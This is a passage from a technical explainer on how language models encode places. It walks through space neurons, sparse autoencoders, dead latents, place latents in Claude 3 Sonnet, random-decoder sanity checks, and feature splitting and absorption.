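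These neurons are better evidence than the probe that the model itself uses location, because their weights came only from training the model to predict text, while the researchers trained the probe to predict coordinates. But researchers who search a whole model for the closest match will always find some neuron that partly resembles the probe, so they also need to test whether the neurons affect the model's predictions.

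Gurnee and Tegmark set two space neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most for each neuron. For one neuron, all ten concerned climate, and seven were codes from the Köppen climate classification. In a sentence about the dry tropical savanna climate of Bom Jesus, the loss on the correct code rose by 2.1, so its probability fell to about an eighth of its former value. For the other neuron, the correct word was "Europe" in five of the ten cases, including one about Mount Etna.

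Both neurons therefore affect predictions for which location is useful. But these examples are the most extreme cases from articles chosen partly because they were about places, so they don't show how much the neurons matter on average or whether they also respond to things unrelated to geography. The neuron that affects climate codes might respond mainly to climate, and correlate with latitude only because climate does.

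Space neurons, like a good probe score, are compatible with both overlapping and separate directions. Gurnee and Tegmark expected features to be in superposition, which would make single neurons "the wrong level of analysis". They treated the neurons as a lower bound on the geographic information in the model and proposed using sparse autoencoders to find the model's own geographic features. De Sabbata and colleagues later trained one on the layer-15 vectors from Mistral-7B.

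## Separating place features with sparse autoencoders

When both Northern Ireland and New York State stand out on a map, we can't tell from it which direction, if any, the model uses for each. A researcher could look for those directions with a probe, but only after thinking of the feature and labelling examples of it. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is trained on a large collection of activation vectors and learns a set of directions, so that it can rebuild each vector from only a few of them. Arora and colleagues did much the same for word vectors with an older algorithm.

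### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder converts an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector of weights and cᵢ is a constant. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each latent, and adds these directions up in proportion to the latents' values:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The constant vector b represents what all the activation vectors have in common. The remaining terms have the same form as the earlier formula, which writes an activation vector as a sum of features. If training succeeds, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature and zᵢ is that feature's value.

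An ideal autoencoder for the three places whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane has three latents, one for each place. Each latent uses its place's direction as both its encoder weights and its decoder direction. The autoencoder then recovers three features from two dimensions, as long as only one place is active at a time.

Training also has to limit how many latents are active at once, because an autoencoder could rebuild its input accurately without finding anything about the model. With 8,192 latents, for example, it could copy any 4,096-dimensional vector perfectly by using two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values.

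One way is to charge for activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking zᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to compensate.

The penalty also makes the activations of active latents too small. Suppose a single latent with a direction of length one represents a feature of value x with an activation of z. The loss is (x − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = x − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of value 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 gets an activation of 0.

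Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error with no penalty added. They found that, for the same number of active latents, TopK autoencoders reconstructed the vectors more accurately than those trained with the penalty.

### Choosing the data, layer, size and sparsity

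An autoencoder can only learn features that occur in its training data. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on general text similar to the language model's training text. The vectors for such text contain features for grammar, tone and subject as well as places, and the autoencoder has to separate them all.

Both teams trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, but at different depths. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. They also suspect that models spread some features over several layers, which the residual stream can help capture because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers. For models of the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through, where they expected many features but less specialisation in predicting the next token than in the final layers.

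More latents generally gave better results on the measures that Gao and colleagues tried, such as how well a single latent could predict a known property of the text. But reconstruction accuracy can be misleading. They point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with *k* = 1 could rebuild every vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, and would reveal no structure.

A very small *k* forces the autoencoder to leave out features that matter, but reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the number of dimensions. A *k* of 4,096 would permit the copying solution above, which never has more than 4,096 latents active at once because only one of each pair can be positive.

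We can also check how much an autoencoder misses by replacing the language model's original vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and an autoencoder of 16 million latents, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. So even a very large autoencoder leaves out a lot that the model uses.

### Latents that never activate

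In many autoencoders, a large share of the latents are dead, meaning they are zero on every training vector. A dead latent's value before the ReLU may always be negative, or, with TopK, it may be positive but never among the *k* largest. A small change to the latent's encoder weights then doesn't change the loss, so training leaves those weights as they are.

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how much text the researchers check. Both teams used 10 million tokens, so a good latent for a village that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that some of its "dead" latents still activated occasionally. But it attributed them to poor training, and found that newer designs had more of them when few latents could be active at once.

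Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started training with the encoder weights equal to the decoder directions and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error. With both changes, only 7% of the latents were dead in their autoencoder with 16 million latents.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) explains why feature death is much worse in some models than in others. Suppose one dimension of the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets about 10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. The other dimensions can barely affect the result, so the first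 latent is always active and the second never is.

They measure the problem by γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Before any training, the share of latents that are negative on every one of 100,000 inputs is about

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If γ is 1, this is about one latent in 100,000. If γ is 10, it is a third of them. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the initial death rates well. Subtracting the average vector from the data before training removed this cause of death in every model they tested. They were able to train autoencoders without any dead latents on all the language models in their collection.

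### Place latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
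| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Anthropic has not disclosed how many dimensions the model has. If it had 20,000, the largest autoencoder would have 600 live latents per dimension. That ratio fits the superposition hypothesis but isn't independent evidence for it, because the researchers chose the number of latents in advance. Larger autoencoders also split some latents into narrower ones, so the count partly reflects the size they chose.

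The latents seem to differ from the model's individual units. In a random sample of latents from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. The latents didn't correlate strongly with single dimensions of the residual stream either.

Many latents respond to places, including countries, cities, neighbourhoods and famous buildings. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and it activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also activates on photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text,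 so it must respond to more than the English words.

The weak activations are harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues suggest that their strength may reflect how certain or central the reference is, or that the autoencoder may separate features imperfectly. They also mention possible interference, which could come from an overlapping direction for a landmark such as Alcatraz.

The Golden Gate Bridge also has more than one latent. At the word "Bridge" in its name, the most active latents include one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and one for famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. So the model seems to combine a feature for this particular bridge with features for attributes it shares with other things.

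To test whether the latent affects the model's behaviour, the researchers fixed its value at ten times the highest they had observed. The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. These results show that later layers use the directions as information about bridges, which a probe cannot establish. However, a value ten times the maximum never occurs in normal use, so the experiment doesn't show how much the latent affects behaviour at ordinary values.

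In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues tested latents at their ordinary strength. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active latent to zero in turn. The five latents whose removal most reduced the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, removing the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. The model therefore seems to use "in California" as a step in working out a capital. The researchers admit that they picked a favourable example, and that the method gave less clear results on some other sentences.

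This example also shows that a latent's activation strength is a poor guide to its importance. The California latent was only the 97th most active in the sentence about the capital.

### Places without a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. For each borough, they entered a phrase ending in its name, took the five most active latents and asked Claude to describe what activates them. A human then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to that borough.

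The paper attributes the gaps to how rarely some names occur. For cities, animals, foods and chemical elements, an autoencoder had an even chance of containing a latent for an item whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that frequency is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. An autoencoder would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of containing one for a town mentioned once in a billion tokens.

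Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in toy models, but here it is the autoencoder that leaves out the rarest features. The missing boroughs may have directions in Claude that the autoencoder failed to find, or Claude may identify them by combining other features. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

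"Scaling Monosemanticity" says its search is quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. It predicts that finding the rest with current methods would take more computation than training the model did. The number of place latents found so far therefore can't be used to estimate how many geographic features the model has. The count could be too low because rare places are missing, or too high because several latents each capture part of one feature.

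### Later work on spatial features

Most work since 2024 has improved the method, with techniques such as TopK and remedies for dead latents, and much less of it concerns geography. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B as the models solved abstract spatial puzzles, such as working out which way someone faces after several turns. About 3–5% of the latents responded selectively to directions, coordinates or spatial relations. Different kinds of puzzle shared only 12–18% of these latents.

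An and colleagues report that removing the most important spatial latents reduced accuracy by 14.5% on puzzles about following movement instructions and by 29% on puzzles about orientation. The second figure warrants caution because no model had scored above 28% on the orientation puzzles, which the paper describes as near chance. The reduction must therefore be relative. The puzzles also contain no real places, and a model could have a latent for "north" without having one for a country such as Norway.

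Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to networks that produce a vector for a location on Earth, often from satellite images. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) introduces a score for whether a latent responds to one local area or to places all over the world. That score could be useful for language models too, because Moran's I alone doesn't distinguish one large cluster from two distant ones.

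### 154 live latents for 20,343 places

De Sabbata and colleagues applied the method directly to place names in a language model. They took the vectors from layer 15 of Mistral-7B, one for each of the 20,343 place names with its region, and trained an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, eight for each of the 4,096 dimensions. They used TopK with *k* set to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192, and trained each version for 300 passes over the names in batches of 32. They kept the version with a *k* of 2,048 because it had the best final training loss, and then calculated Moran's I for each of its latents.

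They found 67 latents that met the same threshold for spatial clustering as before, and described four examples:

- One is high in Wales, which the prompts for Welsh places named.
- One is high throughout southern Italy and low in the rest of Italy, the United Kingdom and the American states.
- One is high in north-eastern Italy, especially around Venice, and in north-western England, especially around Liverpool.
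- One is high for several large cities, including New York City, Philadelphia, London, Manchester and Milan.

Naples and New York City are at almost the same latitude, but the southern Italy latent is low in New York, so it doesn't simply track latitude. It could still be a value code for north and south within Italy, because a ReLU applied to such a code would give zero in the north and rising values in the south. Or it could add up contributions from the names of the southern provinces, which were in the prompts.

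The city latent is more informative, since the prompts didn't mention population. It could reflect an attribute such as "large city", shared by places far apart. But large cities also tend to have familiar names that the model splits into fewer tokens, which affects an average over tokens. We could test whether this explains the latent by using small villages whose names are common words, such as Hope in Derbyshire.

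The most important result is that 99.53% of the latents were zero for every place name. The remaining numbers follow from this.

| Latents | Number | Share of all latents | Share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32,768 | 100% | – |
| Always zero | about 32,614 | 99.53% | – |
| Live | about 154 | 0.47% | 100% |
| Live and spatially clustered | 67 | 0.20% | 44% |
| Live but not clustered | about 87 | 0.27% | 56% |

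The autoencoder therefore has about 154 usable directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Even if each were a genuine feature, they could all lie at right angles to each other and take up less than 4% of the dimensions. The autoencoder has eight times as many latents as the model has dimensions, but almost all of them are dead, so this ratio isn't evidence of superposition. The small number of live latents isn't evidence against superposition either, because 154 latents could not have found thousands of place features if they existed.

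Only 0.2% of the latents are spatially clustered. Judging from the table, this is mostly because so many latents died, since dead latents have no variation and Moran's I is undefined for them. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest instead that geographic information is sparse and diffuse, or that superposition entangles it with other concepts. Among the live latents, 44% are clustered, compared with 15% of the model's own dimensions in the three layers that the researchers examined earlier. This is some support for their view that the latents form clearer geographic patterns.

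However, the region names in the prompts could again account for much of the clustering. The prompts named the four countries of the United Kingdom, four American states and more than a hundred Italian provinces, so 154 latents would be enough for each region name to have its own.

### Why so few latents survived

The top-k step can't have made this decomposition sparse by the end of training. With ordinary random starting weights, about half of the 32,768 latents would be positive for any given name, so the step would have kept the maximum of 2,048. By the end, no name could activate more than about 154 latents, so the limit of 2,048 removed nothing. The loss contained no penalty either, so only the ReLU kept any latent at zero.

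The choice of *k* is further evidence for this. A larger *k* normally allows a lower loss, so we would expect 8,192 to do best. But 2,048 did better, which suggests that something other than *k* decided the outcome, perhaps how many latents happened to survive in each version.

We can only guess why the rest died. All the prompts have the same form, and averaging over tokens makes their vectors more alike, so the average vector may be long compared with the differences between places. If so, γ, as Simon and colleagues define it, would be high, which anyone could check from the published data. With a high γ, an update that pushes a latent below zero for one name would tend to push it below zero for all of them. De Sabbata and colleagues describe neither of the countermeasures that Gao and colleagues used.

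Whatever the cause, the dead latents make the latent for Venice and Liverpool hard to interpret. De Sabbata and colleagues consider the two cities' shared history as ports and industrial centres, but note that this would not explain why the latent is low for Genoa. They therefore regard the latent as apparently polysemantic. Simon and colleagues warn that when most latents are dead, the rest have to represent more features each, which can bring back the superposition that the autoencoder was supposed to remove. The autoencoder may therefore have combined Venice and Liverpool even if Mistral-7B represents them separately.

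The small dataset is another weakness. The encoder and decoder together have about 268 million weights, while the 20,343 vectors contain only about 83 million numbers. An autoencoder of this size could in principle memorise the whole dataset, using one latent per place and leaving thousands unused. It evidently didn't, but a low training loss would not have shown success. De Sabbata and colleagues held out no names for testing because they weren't trying to build an autoencoder that works on other data.

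They call the experiment preliminary and say the dead latents show that a better decomposition is needed. They suggest extracting the activations differently, changing the autoencoder's size or how it enforces sparsity, or training it differently. They also suggest that so many latents may be unnecessary for a small dataset on one subject.

### What a better autoencoder would need

The training data should be ordinary text, with a separate vector for each token. An autoencoder trained only on place names can't show whether the direction for Cardiff overlaps with directions for tax or rugby. Training would also take a lot of text. If a town comes up once in ten million tokens, it would appear about 4,000 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. Text chosen for its many place names, such as travel writing or local news, would reduce the amount needed.

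A suitable *k* would probably be in the tens or low hundreds. Gao and colleagues made many of their comparisons with 32 or 128 active latents, and the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged fewer than 300. Subtracting the average vector and adding a loss term for dead latents should keep most of the dictionary in use. Most latents can stay in use even when the data are narrow. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on vectors for the abstracts of scientific papers, with separate autoencoders for astronomy and computer science. Latents died only in the autoencoders with a *k* of 16, and in the astronomy example shown in the paper, all had recovered by the end of training.

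To check for memorisation, researchers should keep some places out of the training data and report how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds their vectors. They should test the latents on sentences that don't name the region. For example, a latent for Wales should respond to sentences that mention "Swansea" but not "Wales". They should also put the reconstructions back into Mistral-7B and check whether the model can still answer questions about those places.

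To show that places alone outnumber Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions, researchers would need to find more than 4,096 live latents that each stand for a different geographic feature. Clear patterns on a map would not be enough to show that the latents do this, because *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, for vectors that describe the Earth's surface, sparsity alone makes latents geographically specific.

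## Checking that the separated features are real

Even if a better autoencoder found more than 4,096 live latents for places in Mistral-7B, it would still be unclear whether they were features of the model or a by-product of the method. Hänni and colleagues raised this doubt in 2024, writing that it was unclear how much the interpretable directions found by sparse autoencoders support the superposition hypothesis. Since then, researchers have compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that have random parts, and the two scored almost the same on several common measures of success.

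### Whether interpretable latents are evidence of superposition

An autoencoder could produce a long list of latents even for a model that stored all its features at right angles, so a long list is little evidence of superposition. People may also find latents interpretable even if the model never uses them. Hänni and colleagues urge caution for this reason, because they proved that even random weights make combinations of features readable.

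One reply is that not every set of vectors can be rebuilt from a few latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial vectors made from sparse features with random noise of the same mean and spread. The autoencoders needed much less activity to rebuild the vectors made from features than to rebuild the noise with the same accuracy. By this reasoning, an accurate sparse reconstruction of a language model's vectors would be evidence of sparse features.

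However, when the researchers then passed both sets through a small network with random weights, most of the difference disappeared. The random network made even the noise fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely, so a sparse reconstruction can come partly from the network's architecture.

Adjusting some latents changes what a model does, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. This is good evidence that the model uses those directions, but researchers have tested only some latents this way, and we can't infer from these tests whether the model has more features than dimensions.

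### An autoencoder with an untrained decoder

If the learned directions matter, an autoencoder with random directions should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder weights instead. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

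One of their tests edits facts about cities. The researchers replace some of the latent values at the word "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", then check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, because it never changes the chosen fact and always leaves the others alone. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B.

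| Autoencoder | Variance explained | City-editing score | Editing score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.07–0.12 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The autoencoder whose decoder stayed near its random starting values almost matched the fully trained one, including on interpretability. To measure interpretability, the researchers had one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description which texts activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the autoencoder with the near-random decoder and 90% for the fully trained one, compared with 50% for guessing.

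These near ties are less damaging than they look, because the "nearly random" decoder could still learn a great deal. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.09. With a completely fixed decoder, the autoencoder did clearly worse at reconstruction, and its editing score was less than half as far above 0.5.

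But the fixed decoder matched the trained one on a test relevant to geographic features. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single latent that best identified a concept, such as a language or a profession, and used it to classify texts. With 225 active latents, accuracy was 0.70 for both decoders. They suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. Finding one latent that responds to Wales is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the model's direction for Wales.

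They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method itself.

### The same test on maps

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* applied the random-decoder test to geographic data. Its vectors, called Earth embeddings, come from models that summarise a year of satellite observations of each ten-metre square of land, not from language models. One set, AlphaEarth, has 64 dimensions and the other, Tessera, has 128. The researchers trained autoencoders with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active at a time, and compared them with versions whose decoders stayed random.

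They calculated Moran's I for each latent over 1,500 patches of land around the world, counting the eight nearest patches as neighbours. With so few patches, the statistic measures clustering over hundreds of kilometres.

| Measure | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Median Moran's I, trained autoencoder | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Median Moran's I, random decoder | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Median Moran's I, original dimensions | 0.65 | 0.47 |
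| Variance explained, trained autoencoder | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Variance explained, random decoder | 77.5% | 53.4% |

Moran's I could not distinguish learned directions from random ones. Repeating the random version with two other random decoders gave medians from 0.20 to 0.23. The measure probably fails here because nearby places have similar embeddings, so a map of almost any direction shows some clustering.

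The latents also looked specific whether or not the decoder was trained. The researchers checked each latent against 20 kinds of land cover and terrain, such as cropland, water and ridges. On AlphaEarth, 94% of latents with a trained decoder matched at most one kind, compared with 89% of those with a random decoder. The original dimensions matched a median of 12 kinds each.

Sparsity alone explains most of this. To count as a match, a latent had to score at least 0.65 at distinguishing a class from everything else, where chance is 0.5. A latent active on a share *q* of the class and nowhere else scores 0.5 + *q*/2, so it has to be active on at least 30% of the class to match. The average latent was active on only 1.6% of all land, so most latents matched nothing.

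Language models may behave differently, but the explanation would apply to any model that gives nearby places similar vectors. The region names in De Sabbata and colleagues' prompts would also have made the vectors similar. Some of the clustering among their 154 live latents could therefore have appeared even if the decoder's directions were random. Training a second autoencoder on the same vectors with a fixed random decoder would show how much. Until someone does this, a clear map of one latent justifies investigating it further but isn't evidence that the model has a feature for that region.

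### A language model with random weights

Besides testing the autoencoder with a random decoder, we can randomise the language model's weights to find out which latents appear without any learned knowledge. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then scored how well an automatically generated description of each latent predicted where it was active.

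Trained and random copies often scored similarly in the larger models, but the random copies scored noticeably lower in the smallest. As a further control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so "Cardiff" never had the same vector twice. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control helps explain the result, because a network with random weights still receives the same vector every time it reads "Cardiff" and transforms it in the same way. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for the word, with an accurate description, even though the network contains no information about the city. Heap and colleagues also show that superposition in the input survives multiplication by a random matrix. If the input is a sum of feature directions, the output is a sum of the same features along new directions.

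The latents did differ in complexity. Those from random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. This is another reason to test a latent for Wales on sentences that never mention Wales. We wouldn't expect a fully random model to group Swansea, Tenby and Cardiff, but one that kept its trained token vectors and was otherwise random might, because static word vectors already contain some geography. Researchers should therefore run both versions.

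Heap and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons that favoured trained models. In one, interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In the other, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't establish that autoencoders learn something from trained language models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

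### Repeated training runs

Retraining an autoencoder from different random starting weights can reveal latents that depend on those weights. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites several studies in which repeated runs produced different dictionaries.

Researchers should match each latent with the most similar direction from another run, rather than just compare average scores. The random decoders in the Earth-embedding study had almost the same scores from run to run, even though their directions were unrelated. Researchers also need to know how similar the best match would be by chance. In AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, the closest of 1,024 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with a given direction. In Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would reach only about 0.065.

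A latent for Wales that reappears in every run is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. It could still come from the word "Wales" in the prompts, since every run uses the same ones. A latent that doesn't reappear may still be meaningful, because two runs might divide the same range of latitudes at different points.

### Reconstruction error

In the Earth-embedding study, reconstruction error separated trained from random decoders much more clearly than any other measure. With AlphaEarth, the random decoder left about eight times as much variance unexplained as the trained one. But training minimises this error, so a trained decoder should do better whenever the data have any structure it can learn.

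Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They generated vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, the TopK version recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of them came close to only 3.

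When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This would be a serious problem when looking for features that represent small towns. But the test is harsh, because by the approximate formula given earlier for recovery by search, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 200 dimensions, twice as many as these vectors had.

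The most relevant comparison for superposition is with directions that don't overlap. The Earth-embedding study made this comparison using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation they capture. The first 16 components explained 70% of the variance in AlphaEarth. Choosing the best 16 of all 64 components separately for each location raised this to 88%. The trained autoencoder, also with 16 active directions, reached 97%. About two-thirds of its advantage over the first 16 components therefore came from choosing directions to suit each location, which doesn't require overlap.

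We would expect the remaining third if there were more features than dimensions, but it doesn't prove that there are. Another set of perpendicular directions might do better than principal components, and an autoencoder can also gain accuracy by splitting one continuous quantity into many latents.

### Held-out places

The Earth-embedding study tested its autoencoder on about 100,000 patches held out of training, so memorisation can't explain the results. The held-out patches were chosen at random, so a typical one had a training patch within about 20 kilometres. As with probes, a random split can't show whether the latents would work on a continent missing from the training data. The random decoder also explained 77.5% of the variance on held-out patches, so a high score on them doesn't mean that the directions are right.

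With a language model, what to hold out depends on which latents the code contains. If researchers remove every mention of Swansea from the autoencoder's training data, latents for Wales, ports and latitude should still respond to the city. But the autoencoder can't learn a latent for Swansea itself, so it would reconstruct part of the vector badly even if everything it had learned was correct. To test a latent for Swansea, researchers should keep some mentions in the training data and hold out other sentences about the city.

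### Twenty latents from one north-south axis

Even if latents pass all these checks, counting them can give the wrong number of features, because an autoencoder may divide one feature among several latents. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Suppose a model represents every place as

h = p + t·u

where p is a direction meaning "this is a place", u is a direction for latitude, and *t* runs from −1 at the South Pole to 1 at the North Pole. The two directions have length one and are at right angles, so there is no superposition. An autoencoder could rebuild every place perfectly with three latents, for p, u and −u, since a latent's value can't be negative. Nearly every place would then have two active latents.

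Now suppose the autoencoder uses TopK, and the rest of the sentence takes up all but one of the active latents, leaving one for this part of the vector. As *t* goes from −1 to 1, the vector rotates through 90 degrees. Twenty latents can divide this range into slices of 4.5 degrees, with one latent's direction in the middle of each slice. Every place's vector is then within 2.25 degrees of some latent's direction, so one active latent per place explains about 99.8% of the variance.

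Cardiff's latent would respond to every place between about 46 and 55 degrees north, from Geneva to Newcastle, and nowhere else. All twenty latents would have tidy maps and simple descriptions. A researcher who mistook these latents for features would count twenty overlapping directions in a two-dimensional space. That would meet the formal definition of superposition, even though the model has only two perpendicular features. If an autoencoder divided both latitude and longitude into 64 parts, it would have 4,096 regional latents, which is also the number of dimensions in Mistral-7B. The same can happen if the model arranges places along a curve.

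Training autoencoders of several sizes can reveal such splitting. If a larger autoencoder has more, narrower bands, but their directions still span only two dimensions, the bands are probably slices of a continuous quantity. Latents for separate features, such as countries, should add new dimensions until they span the whole space.

The Earth-embedding study had a similar result. For five of the six leading principal components, the closest latent was one of the six latents that contributed most to the reconstructions. Each of these latents covered only one end of its component, and therefore one part of the world. Woody vegetation also had separate latents for different climates, including one mostly in tropical rainforest climates and another mostly in subarctic and continental ones. According to the study, field data would be needed to determine whether these latents separate types of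 vegetation or only regions.

### Absorption

In a related error, called absorption, a general latent fails to activate where it should because a more specific latent also represents the general feature. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length one for "in Wales" and "Cardiff", and its vector for Cardiff is their sum. An autoencoder with a latent for each direction would activate both at a value of 1, so a penalty of λ times the total activation would be 2λ. If its Cardiff latent instead had the direction of the sum, that latent alone could reconstruct the vector exactly at a value of √2, reducing the penalty to about 1.41λ.

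The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "Wales" latent that responds to Swansea and Tenby but not to Cardiff. A researcher who mapped its responses would find Cardiff missing and might conclude that the model doesn't connect Cardiff with Wales. A linear probe for Wales could correct this mistake, since it would still find the feature in Cardiff's vector. If other towns also have their own latents, each may contain another copy of the Wales direction, so counting the latents that seem to carry information about Wales is a poor way to estimate how many Welsh features the model has.

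One remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to rebuild each vector twice, once with all its latents and once with only a small fixed group of them. This makes the latents in the small group more likely to represent broad features and to stay active when those features are present. Without such a remedy, absorption can also distort measurements of overlap. In the example, the directions of the Wales and Cardiff latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the model's own directions for the two features are at right angles.

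## Measuring how place directions overlap

Absorption can distort the overlap between latents, so estimating each place's direction from the activation vectors is safer. A large overlap between the Cardiff and Swansea directions can have several causes, and only some of them involve a shortage of dimensions.

### From sentences to cosines

To estimate a direction for Cardiff, we can run the model on many sentences that mention it, average the activation vectors at the last token of the name, and subtract the average over all places. The subtraction removes what all place names have in common, which would otherwise make every pair look similar. With n places, it also changes the cosine similarity between perpendicular vectors of equal length from 0 to −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.02 for 48 places and negligible for thousands.

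The number of sentences matters because each activation vector also contains information about the rest of its sentence. Suppose this other content is ten times as long as the place's own contribution and varies at random. Averaging over 100 sentences per place shrinks it to the same length as the place's contribution, so two places with identical directions would have a measured cosine similarity of only 0.5. With 10,000 sentences, it would be 0.99. Using the same sentences for every place and changing only the name requires fewer sentences, because subtraction then removes most of the shared content.

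Prieto and colleagues measure overlap within groups of words in a way that also suits groups of places. They square the dot products between different directions, add them up and take the square root. The result is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular. For a single pair of directions in Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions, the natural baseline is 0.016, the typical size of the dot product between random directions.

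Principal component analysis shows how many dimensions the directions occupy. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation vectors for prompts containing geographic terms. They found that 33 components held 90% of the variance, compared with 14 for prompts about time. But this count can miss superposition if the overlapping directions hold little of the variance. For example, if 95% of the squared length of each town's vector came from three shared coordinates and 5% from a direction specific to that town, three components would hold more than 90% of the variance even with ten thousand towns.

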